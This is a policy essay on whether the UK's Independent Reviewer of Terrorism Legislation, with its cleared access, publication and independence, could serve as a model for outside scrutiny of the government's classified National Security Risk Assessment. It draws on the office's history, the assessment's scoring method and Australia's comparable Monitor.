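# The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation as a model for scrutinising secret assessments of extreme risk

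## What the Independent Reviewer is and why the office might suit secret risk assessments

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (the Reviewer) is a British office-holder from outside government who reads secret material, questions the officials who hold it, and reports on how the country's terrorism laws work in practice. The Home Office's advertisement for the latest vacancy, *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), put the work at about three days a week and required Developed Vetting, the most thorough form of British security clearance. Ministers must formally present the Reviewer's reports to both Houses of Parliament, after which anyone can read them.

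The office addresses a problem that arises wherever governments act on secret evidence. When a minister cites intelligence to justify restricting someone's movements or asking Parliament for a new power, critics may doubt the need. The minister replies that they would agree if they had seen the files, and nobody outside government can tell whether that is true. In 2012 ministers told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that British court rulings had put intelligence-sharing with the United States at risk. The committee could not see the intelligence. It wrote that without access it had "no way of testing what is said" and depended wholly on the Reviewer, who had put the questions to the agencies himself.

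That Reviewer was the barrister David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017 and has written the fullest account of it. In a February 2014 lecture, *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, he described the office as a combination of three ordinary ideas. The government chooses someone for their independence from it, gives them unrestricted access to classified documents and national security staff, and promptly publishes their conclusions, favourable or not, to Parliament and the public as well as to ministers. The office would be of little use if any one of these were missing. For example, a reviewer who had security clearance but could not publish would only be telling ministers about files they already have.

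Anderson argued that, with all of them in place, ministers find it much harder to fall back on "If you had seen what I have seen", because the Reviewer has seen it. The Reviewer's approval is therefore valuable, and their criticism can be devastating. Anderson acknowledged that a Reviewer might have "gone rogue or gone native", and he was also describing his own job. In 2014 he knew of only two governments that accepted review on these terms. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026), his successor but one, counts two foreign counterparts, one in Australia and, since 2024, one in Ireland.

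### From the Birmingham bombings to Lord Elton's undertaking

On 21 November 1974 the Birmingham pub bombings killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act banned the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, allowed ministers to exclude people from Great Britain or from Northern Ireland, and gave the police wide new powers to arrest and detain people and to check travellers at ports. The powers lapsed unless both Houses renewed them, every six months at first and every twelve months after March 1976.

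Members needed some basis for judging a renewal. In March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, spoke of the need for independent "reassurance and information" for people worried about civil liberties, and that December the government commissioned Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess the Acts. Ministers asked him to accept that terrorism legislation was still needed and to examine how well it worked and how it affected individual liberty. He reported in August 1978. The government accepted some of his recommendations, including a seven-day limit on detention under the port powers and the publication of quarterly statistics, which Anderson thought crucial for every reviewer since. It rejected his recommendation that the offence of withholding information about terrorism should lapse in Great Britain.

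Earl Jellicoe, a Conservative, repeated the exercise in 1983. He made more than 50 recommendations and complained that Parliament's annual renewal debates were brief and perfunctory.

The modern office grew out of an attempt to improve those debates. In 1984, while the Lords considered a new Prevention of Terrorism Bill, Lord Henderson of Brompton proposed that a commission of three Privy Counsellors (senior public figures bound by an oath of confidentiality) review the powers each year. One supporter, Lord Wigoder, asked how else Parliament would get the "raw material" for an accurate judgment. Statistics would show how many people the police had detained, but not the spirit in which officials were operating the Act.

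On 8 March, Lord Elton, the Home Office minister, declined the commission and gave a binding undertaking to appoint one person instead, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary debate. He said that three commissioners would look like a tribunal and that each additional reader of secret files might frighten people such as police informers, however mistaken their fears. The reviewer would see relevant papers and ministerial correspondence and could question officials and ministers. He would not hear appeals or decide whether a particular person's detention was wrong. His job was to examine how ministers and police were using the powers overall and to draw any change in the pattern to Parliament's attention. His report would come out in good time before the renewal debate, and he could put sensitive points in unpublished letters, a forerunner of the classified annex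 (a secret section sent to ministers but left out of the published report).

Elton also wanted the reviewer to be "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", since some of the information behind those conclusions would stay secret. Anderson treats this passage as part of the founding text of modern independent review. Readers who doubt an ordinary expert report can check its working, but they can check only some of the Reviewer's. For the rest, they must decide whether to believe the Reviewer on the strength of his or her reputation, and the government that withholds the evidence also chooses the Reviewer.

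Elton asked the Lords to leave all of this out of the Bill so that the role could adapt, and Henderson withdrew his amendment. The office therefore began as a ministerial promise, with no basis in statute.

### The reviewers since 1984

According to Anderson and the Independent Reviewer's website, eight people have done the job since that promise. For the first three, the dates are the years their reports covered.

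| Reviewer | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Cyril Phillips | 1984–1985 | The temporary terrorism laws |
| Viscount Colville | 1986–1992 | The same, with emergency laws for Northern Ireland |
| John Rowe | 1993–2000 | The same |
| Lord Carlile | September 2001 – February 2011 | The Terrorism Act 2000, control orders |
| David Anderson | February 2011 – February 2017 | Terrorism laws, and a report on surveillance powers |
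| Max Hill | March 2017 – October 2018 | Terrorism laws, and reports on the Westminster and London Bridge attacks |
| Jonathan Hall | May 2019 – November 2026 | Terrorism laws, and state threats from February 2024 |
| Rupert Jones | From November 2026 | Terrorism laws and state threats |

The website calls Jones the fifth reviewer, counting from Carlile. It makes sense to start there because the Terrorism Act 2000 gathered the temporary powers into one permanent code. Most of the code needed no annual renewal, so the debates that Elton's reviewer was supposed to inform largely disappeared. Parliament still kept the reviews, and some members thought that permanent powers needed regular scrutiny more than temporary ones had. University of Birmingham researchers who have traced the office's history point out that the Act required the Home Secretary to lay a yearly report on its working before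 Parliament. On the morning of 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks on New York, Carlile, a barrister and former Liberal Democrat MP, agreed to write that report.

New terrorism laws followed throughout the decade, and the most controversial included their own review clauses. The Reviewer's workload and public profile grew with them, but his terms of reference were still the ones Elton had read out in 1984.

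### What the Reviewer may review today

No single Act sets out the Reviewer's mandate, duties and powers. Anderson called the statutory references "scattered and uninformative", and readers still have to go through them one at a time.

The main statutory basis for the office is section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which replaced the reporting duty in the Terrorism Act 2000. It requires the Home Secretary to appoint a person to review the 2000 Act and Part 1 of the 2006 Act. The Reviewer must report at least once every twelve months on the 2000 Act, which contains the legal definition of terrorism, the power to ban organisations, and the main powers of arrest, search and port examination. Reviewing Part 1 of the 2006 Act, which consists largely of further criminal offences, has been optional since 2015, although reviewers have continued to cover both Acts together. The Reviewer must tell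 the Home Secretary by 31 January about any optional review planned for that year. He must also make sure that someone reviews any case in which a court extends a terrorism suspect's detention beyond 14 days, a duty that would matter only if Parliament again allowed such extensions.

The Home Secretary must lay each report before Parliament as soon as she is satisfied that doing so will not prejudice criminal proceedings. Section 36 does not give the Reviewer a right to see secret papers, set a publication deadline in days or weeks, or require ministers to reply. Two of Anderson's three elements therefore depend at least partly on custom.

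Section 20 of the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 covers restrictions that the Home Secretary can place on people she believes to have been involved in terrorism, without a conviction. These measures replaced control orders, which were harsher and also had annual reviews. Parliament at first required a review of the new measures every year, then made it optional in 2015 and annual again for 2022 to 2026. It is optional again from 2027, so Jones is responsible for the last compulsory review.

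The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 added a group of laws that the Reviewer may examine when he chooses:

- Part 1 of the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and Part 2 so far as it concerns terrorism
- the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008
- Part 1 of the 2015 Act itself
- by later amendment, the sentencing rules for crimes with a terrorist connection.

Even the Home Office loses track of some of this: its 2026 advertisement leaves the sentencing rules off the list.

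The Reviewer's remit has shrunk in asset freezing. Under the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010, the Reviewer reported to the Treasury every year on its powers to freeze suspected terrorists' money. Parliament repealed that regime, including the review clause, with effect from 31 December 2020. Section 31 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which replaced it, still provides for a reviewer, but the reviewer may examine only the provisions that ministers refer and may not review decisions to put a particular person or group on the sanctions list. Hall (2022) used this power to examine the counter-terrorism sanctions regulations in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*. The arrangement is still a discouraging precedent for reviewing risk assessments, because a reviewer who can examine only what ministers refer is unlikely to find problems they would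 rather not discuss.

Parliament dealt with state threats, such as espionage, sabotage and covert interference by foreign governments, by creating a second post in 2023. Anderson records in *Shades of Independent Review* (2017) that the additions of 2015 fell short of the broader extension he had wanted, to "terrorism and national security legislation". The second post partly fills that gap. Section 63 of the National Security Act 2023 requires an annual review of Part 1 of that Act (except section 30), of Part 2, and of the port powers that police use against hostile state activity. It is more detailed than section 36. The minister may remove material from a report on grounds such as national security, after consulting the reviewer, and must then tell Parliament that material has been removed.

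Hall became the first state-threats reviewer while keeping the terrorism post, and Jones now holds both. In May 2025 Hall recommended a power to ban state-backed bodies, similar to the power to ban terrorist groups. Defence Online (2026) reports that the resulting National Security (State Threats) Act became law on 8 July 2026. According to the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the new power falls within Part 1 of the 2023 Act, which the state-threats reviewer already reviews under section 63.

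Ministers can also ask for reports on matters outside these statutes, and the Reviewer can start some on his own initiative. Anderson's 2015 report on surveillance, *A Question of Trust*, laid the foundations for the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Hall reported on terrorism in prisons and on how police, probation and prison services manage released offenders who pose a terrorist risk. Those two reports are perhaps the nearest the office has come to reviewing a risk assessment, because Hall examined how officials judge and handle a danger as well as how they use a legal power. According to the Reviewer's website, he cannot investigate individual complaints or provide redress, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to him.

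### The National Security Risk Assessment and the question of transfer

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of how likely the most serious risks to the country are and how much harm each would do. It covers accidents and natural hazards as well as deliberate attacks. For each risk, officials describe and score a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of events that planners then prepare for. Some are extreme risks, which would do very great harm but are usually unlikely in any one year, such as a severe pandemic or a long national power failure.

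The government publishes the National Risk Register, a version of the NSRA with sensitive detail removed. Anyone can read and dispute it, but a reader cannot tell from the register alone how much officials took out, or whether the missing parts support the published ones.

The Climate Change Committee is a well-known British model of outside scrutiny for long-term risks in general. Parliament set up this expert body under the Climate Change Act 2008 to advise on carbon budgets, which are legal caps on emissions over five-year periods, and to report to Parliament each year on progress. It works and publishes in the open. Part of its influence comes from a "comply or explain" duty, under which a minister who sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one the committee recommended must publish the reasons.

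This works because the evidence is public. Outside scientists can check the committee's figures, and journalists can compare a minister's reasons with its advice. A statutory expert committee that worked as openly could do much to scrutinise the National Risk Register, but it could not do the same for the classified parts of the NSRA. If the assessment described how an attacker might disable the electricity grid, for example, a committee that published all its evidence would have to either work without that description or reveal it to potential attackers.

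A minister can therefore dismiss criticism of a secret risk assessment by saying that the country has planned for the right scenario while declining to describe it. Critics who think officials have misjudged its likelihood or the damage it would cause have no way to pursue the objection. The same impasse arose over terrorism powers, and the UK created the office of Independent Reviewer in response.

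Anderson closed his 2014 lecture by suggesting that other areas of UK law might benefit from similar scrutiny. The NSRA, however, is a set of official judgments about events that mostly have not happened. The difference could be large, because a reviewer would have far fewer real cases to examine. Police used a single stop-and-search power more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009, whereas a severe pandemic might come once in a generation. No published proposal appears to apply the Reviewer's exact design to the NSRA. It is unclear whether an outsider with cleared access (permission, after security vetting, to read classified papers and question the officials who hold them) could examine the government's secret judgments about extreme risk and tell the public something worth knowing.

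Some parts of the office's design may suit secret risk assessments better than others. Access, publication, government response and independence each depend on a different mix of law and habit, and a reviewer of risk assessments could have some of them without the others.

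## What the National Security Risk Assessment keeps secret and who checks it

### How officials write and score an entry

Every risk in the NSRA has an owner, usually a government department, whose officials write and score its entry. The same department normally leads on planning for that risk, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero does for a national power outage. The officials scoring a risk therefore know the sector well, but they also work for the department that would have to do more to prepare if they judged the risk to be very bad.

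Officials look for possible emergencies in their own policy area, then agree a list with the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has disclosed Cabinet Office guidance to risk owners that lists a lack of evidence among the obstacles to assessing a risk. This is a serious obstacle for extreme risks, because there is little evidence about events that have rarely or never happened.

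The owner next chooses the reasonable worst-case scenario. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report, calls this a subjective judgement, with the chosen scenario falling somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The rest of the process depends on this choice. If officials pick a milder scenario, it will be more likely and less harmful, which changes both its likelihood and impact scores.

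Officials then score the scenario's likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) publishes the scales and examples of how officials measure impact.

| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario happening | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
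| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

For accidents and natural hazards, officials use data, modelling and expert opinion to estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious risks, they look only two years ahead because these risks change faster. Their estimate for an attack combines the attackers' intent and capability with the vulnerability of their targets.

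Officials plot both kinds of risk on the same risk matrix, even though they assess the two over different time periods. Suppose an attack and a flood each have a 2% chance in any one year. The attack would score 3 for likelihood, since its chance over two years is about 4%. The flood would score 4, since its chance over five years is nearly 10%.

Impact covers harm to human welfare, people's behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each kind of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the results. The top band has no upper limit, so a scenario with 1,500 deaths gets the same score for deaths as one with 500,000. The matrix can therefore identify catastrophic risks but not show which would be the worst.

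For the 2019 assessment, expert groups coordinated by the Cabinet Office challenged each scenario before the department filled in its scores. The department's chief scientific adviser then reviewed the entry. Finally, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees of officials and ministers examined the whole collection and signed it off. Officials now give each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

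The government used to repeat this exercise every two years. Since the 2025 edition it has described the NSRA as a "dynamic" assessment, in which officials can revise a risk whenever the evidence or circumstances change. The public register follows at "appropriate intervals", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Recent editions came out in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. Because officials keep changing the NSRA, an outside reviewer would probably need to see the old scores and the reasons for each revision as well as the current text.

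In the 2025 register, officials gave the failure of water infrastructure an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. Eighteen months later they raised it to 5. The UK Government explained that further analysis had pointed to much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected. It is good that officials corrected the score, but readers of the earlier register could not see the analysis behind the original score, so they could not tell how weak it was.

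### What reaches the public register

The NSRA has an Official-Sensitive version and a Secret version. Official-Sensitive marks everyday government information that needs careful handling, while Secret covers material that could do serious damage if it got out. The government sends the Official-Sensitive version to Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area. England alone has 38 of these forums, so a fair number of people outside central government have already seen it.

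The public gets the National Risk Register, which has grown a great deal. The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks. According to the *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, the 2020 register covered just 38 risks and the 2023 edition covered 89, many of them previously found only in the confidential assessment. Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new National Risk Register* reported that the newly published risks included threats to transatlantic telecommunications cables and malicious uses of drones. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95. Comparing these totals gives only a rough measure of what officials withhold, because they can split or merge risks when moving them from one document to the other.

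The register also contains less information about some of its 95 risks than about others. The matrix has 73 points, and the remaining risks share a point or have none. In the 2025 edition, the UK Government said it had grouped the most sensitive risks by theme and plotted their average scores to protect national security and commercial information.

Averaging can hide information that matters for judging extreme risks. Two scenarios with impact scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two that both score 3. In 2025 the combined likelihood score for conventional (non-cyber) attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. Nobody could tell from the register alone which attacks officials now thought less likely, or whether one had become more likely.

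For some risks, officials publish a description but no score. The 2025 register described a conventional attack on the UK mainland and an attack on a NATO ally, but left both off the matrix. It also removed the score that the 2023 register had included for a malicious drone incident, and its table of changes doesn't include a reason. There may have been a good one, and a reviewer with access to the NSRA could at least confirm that without revealing the score.

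### The Lords committee's findings

The Lords committee examined this system in 2020 and 2021, taking oral evidence from 85 witnesses. It concluded that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". It accepted that some secrecy was important, but thought that fear of criticism could lead officials to use it unnecessarily. It also found that secrecy made it hard for local emergency planners, councils, charities and businesses to get information they needed to prepare.

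Secrecy also affected the quality of the assessment. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies, reviews parts of the NSRA for the government. Its chair, Ian Lisk, told the committee that some member agencies could not review the process from end to end because they lacked the security clearance to read the more classified material.

The committee also criticised the NSRA's method. It said the assessment could not deal properly with risks that set off other risks, and that it neglected dangers that build up slowly, such as antibiotic resistance. It also said the NSRA gave too little weight to unlikely events that would do great harm. The committee warned that the scores could give officials false confidence about which risks to put first.

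Severe space weather is a good example of a linked risk. The committee said a solar storm could disable electricity transformers for weeks or months. It could also knock out satellite navigation and the emergency services' communications, which depend on it. The UK would probably have about 12 hours' warning. The 2025 register lists and scores space weather, failure of the electricity network and loss of satellite navigation separately. A planner who read the entries one at a time might conclude that the country could cope with each, without asking whether it could cope with all three in the same week.

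The bias against unlikely events came partly from the two-year period over which the NSRA then assessed every risk. An event that happens on average once a century has about a 2% chance of happening in any two years, which makes it easy to put off preparing for it. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, told the committee that governments also have little incentive to prepare for a disaster that will probably not happen during their term, and that the public may see such preparations as a waste.

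The Royal Academy of Engineering reached similar conclusions after the Cabinet Office commissioned it in 2021 to review the method used in 2019. The government called this review "semi-independent". The Academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* drew on case studies and on interviews with major public and private organisations that manage large risks. It recommended considering several scenarios for each risk and bringing risk owners together to find connections between risks that none of them would notice alone. The Academy also thought officials should review each risk as often as that risk required, which is close to what they now say they do.

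Its most debatable recommendation was to base decisions mainly on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood. The argument for this is strong where the likelihood figure is little better than a guess. But a government that cannot prepare fully for every catastrophe has to decide which to prepare for first, and it is hard to see how it could do that without considering which are more likely.

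The Covid-19 pandemic had already exposed the weakness of relying on one scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was based on an illness like influenza, while a separate entry for other new infectious diseases projected about 100 deaths. The UK Government has since said that it expected a plan for influenza to work reasonably well for other airborne diseases. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and look harder at prevention, combinations of risks, long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.

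The influenza scenario was in the public register for years, and any scientist could have pointed out that the next pandemic might behave differently. Publication did not lead officials to change the scenario in time, so openness alone is not enough. Somebody also needs to have the job of challenging the assessment, and officials need a reason to listen.

The government has since changed parts of the method. It now looks five years ahead for non-malicious risks, so the chance of a once-a-century event falling within the assessment period rises from about 2% to about 5%. It has moved long-term dangers into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, and risk owners must show how those dangers could make sudden emergencies worse. The 2026 edition also includes eight "linked scenarios", but these appear to be variants of a single risk, such as three different kinds of flooding, so they would not address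 the committee's complaint about one disaster causing another.

In a 2025 update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government decided that lead departments would continue to own the risks, with a stronger role for the Cabinet Office. It argued that departments have the expertise and the relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating their responsibilities at the centre would cause confusion. This is a reasonable argument for having departments manage emergencies, but a weaker one for having them judge whether their own estimates are right.

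### How much of it needs to be secret

The case for a reviewer with cleared access assumes that some of the NSRA has to stay secret. The Lords committee, which had read the Official-Sensitive version, said that "much of this information does not need to be secret" and should be public. In the introduction to the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the committee's report, accepted many of its recommendations and rejected two. They also said that their own review of the NSRA had found that officials could improve how they share the results.

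Officials' later actions support the committee's position. They more than doubled the number of risks in the public register, and by 2026 they were describing their approach as "transparent by default". In January 2025 the Chronic Risks Analysis was classified and the public could see only a list of its headings, but the 2026 guide links to a published version. Officials seem to have concluded that they could safely publish much of this material, which leaves the question of how much more they could release.

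The answer depends on whether the information would help someone cause the harm. Terrorists and hostile governments can adjust their plans after reading a risk register, but publishing information about storms doesn't make them more likely or more severe. The table sorts the main kinds of risk on this basis. The judgments in its last two columns are inferences from the public registers and are open to argument.

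| Kind of risk | Would disclosure help an attacker? | What could be public | What may need to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards and disease | Rarely | Scenarios, scores, evidence and gaps in planning | Details that could help someone imitate an outbreak |
| Accidents and system failures | Sometimes, because an attacker could try to cause the same failure | Scenarios, scores and overall effects | Specific weak points, and the finances of named companies |
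| Terrorism and cyber attacks | Often | The type of attack and its rough effects | Methods, vulnerable targets and intelligence about attackers |
| Armed conflict and state threats | Often, and it could also affect diplomacy | General descriptions | Likelihood estimates, military weaknesses and intelligence |

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) is a published example of the first row. It uses techniques developed for the NSRA to assess infectious diseases and environmental hazards over the next five years. Outside scientists can read and dispute it, so a reviewer with security clearance would add little. The reviewer might even do harm if officials treated their approval as a reason to publish less.

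Accidents are harder to sort. The government already publishes the warning that the whole electricity network could fail and that water, fuel and communications would fail soon afterwards, and everyone benefits from knowing this. But a list of the sites whose loss would bring down the network would help a saboteur, even if officials had drawn it up to plan for accidents. Some information is also commercially sensitive. Publishing a judgment that a major government supplier was close to insolvency might scare off its lenders and cause the insolvency.

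The evidence behind an attack score is the most sensitive material. Officials base the score on attackers' intentions and capabilities and the vulnerability of targets, so a full explanation could reveal what the intelligence agencies know and where defences are weak. The score alone reveals much less. Officials could probably publish more individual attack scores than they do, although an attacker might infer from a sudden change that the authorities had noticed something.

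Only part of the NSRA therefore needs an outside reader with security clearance, mainly the secret material on malicious risks, weak points in infrastructure, and the evidence behind some of the published scores. That reader could also check how risks are ranked against each other, which matters because the government uses the NSRA to help decide which risks deserve the most attention. Only someone who can see both the public and the secret entries can judge whether a pandemic is ranked correctly against an attack that is not described in public.

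### The checks that exist now

Most of the people who check the NSRA work for the government or were chosen by it. Departmental chief scientific advisers know the evidence and can read the drafts, but each reviews their own department's work. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser looks across all the departments near the end of the process, when there are many entries to get through. In 2021, nine expert groups also examined risks affecting several departments, and the Lords committee found that details of their membership were not readily available.

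Officials knew that this was a weakness. Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, told the committee that finding a way to "inject some independent challenge" was probably its highest priority for the next round. Hargreaves wanted people who were both independent and expert. Such people are hard to find, since many of the leading experts on the electricity network, for example, work for the companies that run it or for the department that oversees them.

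Outside experts have had a larger role since then. Panels that review the risks now include people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies as well as government specialists. They look for uncertainties and inconsistent scores, and add information that officials have missed. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for resilience, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 register that the government had brought in external experts to examine its classified risk assessments and challenge its thinking.

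This gives ministers better advice, and it shows that the government is willing to let outsiders read at least some of the secret material. But it does little to help anyone else check the assessment. McFadden did not name the experts or describe what they had disputed, and the register's chapter on method contains no record of how often panels disagreed with departments or how the departments responded. The public would see only the new score if a panel persuaded officials to raise one, and nothing if officials ignored the panel.

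In 2021, checks on whether the country was ready for a risk were even less developed than checks on the assessment of that risk. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to audit a department's preparations formally or to question its plans. The committee called for annual audits and a new independent body. In 2022, ministers agreed with the principle of stronger assurance and promised to pilot higher standards, but they put off a decision on the new body.

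The committee's reading of the NSRA is the closest thing so far to an independent review of it. In June 2021, as the committee's hearings were ending, the government allowed members to see the Official-Sensitive version. They used it to test the conclusions they had drawn from public evidence and witnesses, but did not discuss its contents in their report. They also suggested changes to the NSRA and the wider system in private conversations with two successive ministers, Penny Mordaunt and Michael Ellis.

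This had much in common with the Reviewer's work. People from outside the government read a restricted document, gave ministers detailed advice in private and published their general conclusions, and the government replied in public within four months. The members were also hard to dismiss as naive about security, because they included two former defence secretaries, one of whom, Lord Robertson, had also run NATO. Their judgement that the secrecy was unwarranted carried the kind of authority that Lord Elton had wanted the first reviewer to have.

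But the committee did not report seeing the Secret version, so its judgment about unnecessary secrecy applies to the less sensitive material, which local planners could already read. It gave no examples of information that officials should release, so readers could not check that judgment. It also did not publish its private suggestions to the two ministers, so the public could not compare them with later editions. The Lords had appointed the committee for a single inquiry, and after it reported, it no longer had the access to check whether anyone had acted on its advice.

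## Access to secret material by law and by custom

### Clearance and access

Security clearance means that the government is willing to trust a person with secrets, but it does not entitle them to read any particular file. The department that holds the file still decides whether to show it to them.

That permission can be narrow or broad. The Lords committee on extreme risks had permission to read one named document, the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA. Its members could judge whether the finished text made sense, but finished texts rarely include rejected scenarios or internal disagreements. In practice, the Reviewer can question anyone and ask for any relevant paper, including one he hears about only because an official mentions it in conversation.

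The difference would matter for an entry like the failure of water infrastructure, which officials gave the lowest impact score in 2025 and the highest in 2026. Someone allowed to read only the 2025 entry would have seen the score and the official reasons for it. If they could also have asked for the analysis and talked to the engineers who supplied it, they might have found the mistake before officials did.

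### How the Reviewer works

The Home Office gives the Reviewer a room for reading and storing secret papers. Anderson used it about one day a week, and more often when a report was due. He otherwise worked from his barristers' chambers, as Hall later did.

Anderson thought that effective review required unrestricted access to secret material from the civil service, the police and the intelligence agencies, as well as interviews with the people who produced it. MI5, the domestic security service, briefed him regularly in Northern Ireland. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which assesses the terrorist threat, also briefed him, and he could question its assessments and use them in his reports. His work with the Centre is probably the part of the job most like reviewing the NSRA, because the Centre produces judgments about danger.

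Reviewers also watch officials at work. Anderson observed police checks at 15 airports, seaports and rail terminals, and sat in on meetings about freezing suspects' assets and banning organisations. Since 2019, Hall has attended almost every meeting of the Proscription Review Group, which advises the Home Secretary on which organisations to ban. He praised the level of debate and internal challenge there, which he could not have judged from the group's final recommendations alone.

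Anderson preferred informal conversations and held no formal evidence sessions. He spoke with judges and intelligence chiefs. He also met people subject to the powers, including prisoners, people living under control orders, and people whom police had stopped at ports or arrested. They could tell him things that did not appear in the official files. Since 2012 the Reviewer has also had a specific power to monitor the conditions in which police hold terrorism suspects for more than 48 hours, according to the Independent Reviewer's website.

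Hall often starts from a statistic or a press report and asks officials to explain it. In 2024, for example, one detained suspect's access to a solicitor was delayed. Hall looked into it and concluded there was no cause for concern. He was less satisfied with the figures on the ethnicity of people detained at ports, and wrote that he would keep pushing for answers.

The Reviewer does nearly all of this alone. A law professor, Clive Walker, advises him and sends him reading lists, and Home Office officials help to arrange visits, but he has no staff of his own. Anderson admitted that he failed to do justice to some topics. Lack of time makes the freedom to ask for anything much less useful, and this would be a more serious problem for the NSRA. A reviewer working three days a week would need 43 weeks to spend just one day on each of the roughly 130 risks in the 2019 assessment.

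### The 2012 dispute over secret evidence

Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 gives the Reviewer no right to see secret papers, so access rests on what Anderson called "trust and convention". Anderson reported that successive reviewers had nevertheless received what they needed. Both sides knew that if officials withheld something relevant, the Reviewer could tell Parliament or the press.

Anderson came close to doing this in 2012. In October 2011 the government had proposed letting civil courts use "closed material procedures", in which a judge considers national security evidence that one side is not allowed to see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents that side's interests, but cannot take instructions from them once the secret part of the case has begun. Ministers argued that without the new procedure courts could not fairly try some cases, such as a claim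 against the government over mistreatment abroad that could be answered only with secret documents.

Critics could not check whether such cases existed. The proposals fell outside the Reviewer's statutory duties, but similar procedures already applied to control orders, and in January 2012 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Anderson for his view. He requested briefings from the government, then told the committee in public that they had not answered all his questions. He said he did not know whether security officials were being too cautious with him or, more worryingly, the government lacked the evidence to support its case.

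The government then gave Anderson unrestricted access to the files of seven cases, apparently in response. He read all the secret material and discussed it with the departments and agencies involved, and with the independent barristers representing them. By 19 March he had sent the committee his cautious conclusion that there was a "small but indeterminate category" of cases in which it was better for the procedure to be available, despite its faults.

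The seven files could show that such cases existed but not how common they were, and Anderson's wording reflects this. The result also depended on how the seven were chosen, which his lecture does not explain. The committee could not read the files and did not accept his conclusion uncritically, but it now had the opinion of someone who had read them and had already shown he was willing to embarrass the government.

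The committee also relied on Anderson to test the government's warning about intelligence-sharing with the United States. The dispute was about the "control principle", under which a country that supplies intelligence controls whether the recipient discloses it. British courts had taken the view that they could release American material in open proceedings even when the United States objected. Anderson questioned the British agencies, then travelled to Washington to question officials at the White House, the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. He reported that the Americans really were nervous about disclosure, and the committee accepted his evidence.

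Anderson largely supported the government on the secret facts but opposed it on an important point of policy. He thought judges, rather than one of the parties, should decide whether a case needed the closed procedure. The committee agreed, and after several government defeats and concessions, amendments to that effect became part of the Justice and Security Act 2013. During the debates, 31 members of the two Houses referred to his evidence 87 times, and about half of those references concerned his conclusions on classified matters.

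The episode shows that custom can produce full access even when officials are reluctant, but the circumstances were favourable. Ministers wanted Parliament to pass a controversial law, the committee was asking awkward questions, and Anderson's support would be valuable. Ministers don't need Parliament's approval to revise the NSRA, so a reviewer who complained publicly about an inadequate briefing on solar storms might get a much slower response.

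### Legal powers in Australia

Australia's closest equivalent is the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor. Like the Reviewer, the Monitor is a part-time outsider who examines whether security laws are necessary and proportionate. The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* sets out the Monitor's powers in detail.

The Monitor can summon a person to a hearing, question them under oath and require them to bring documents. He can also demand information or documents in writing without holding a hearing. In either case he must give at least 14 days' notice. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a fine.

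The Act also protects officials from breaking secrecy laws when they answer the Monitor's formal demand. This protection may be as useful as the threat of prison, because it helps an official who thinks the Monitor should see a paper when their agency would prefer to withhold it. Section 36 offers British officials no similar protection.

These powers have limits. The Monitor must agree with each agency how to protect its classified documents and return them as soon as possible after examining them. The 2010 Act also excludes reviewing the agencies' priorities or use of resources from the Monitor's functions. A similar exclusion would severely restrict a reviewer of the NSRA, since one purpose of that assessment is to help the government decide its priorities.

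Australia's parliament revised the Act in December 2025 through the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025*. The Monitor can now review any federal law on his own initiative, so far as it relates to counter-terrorism or national security. The amendments also gave him complete discretion in how he does his job and freedom from direction by anyone, subject to the rest of the law. The version of the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation still includes the powers to summon witnesses and demand documents.

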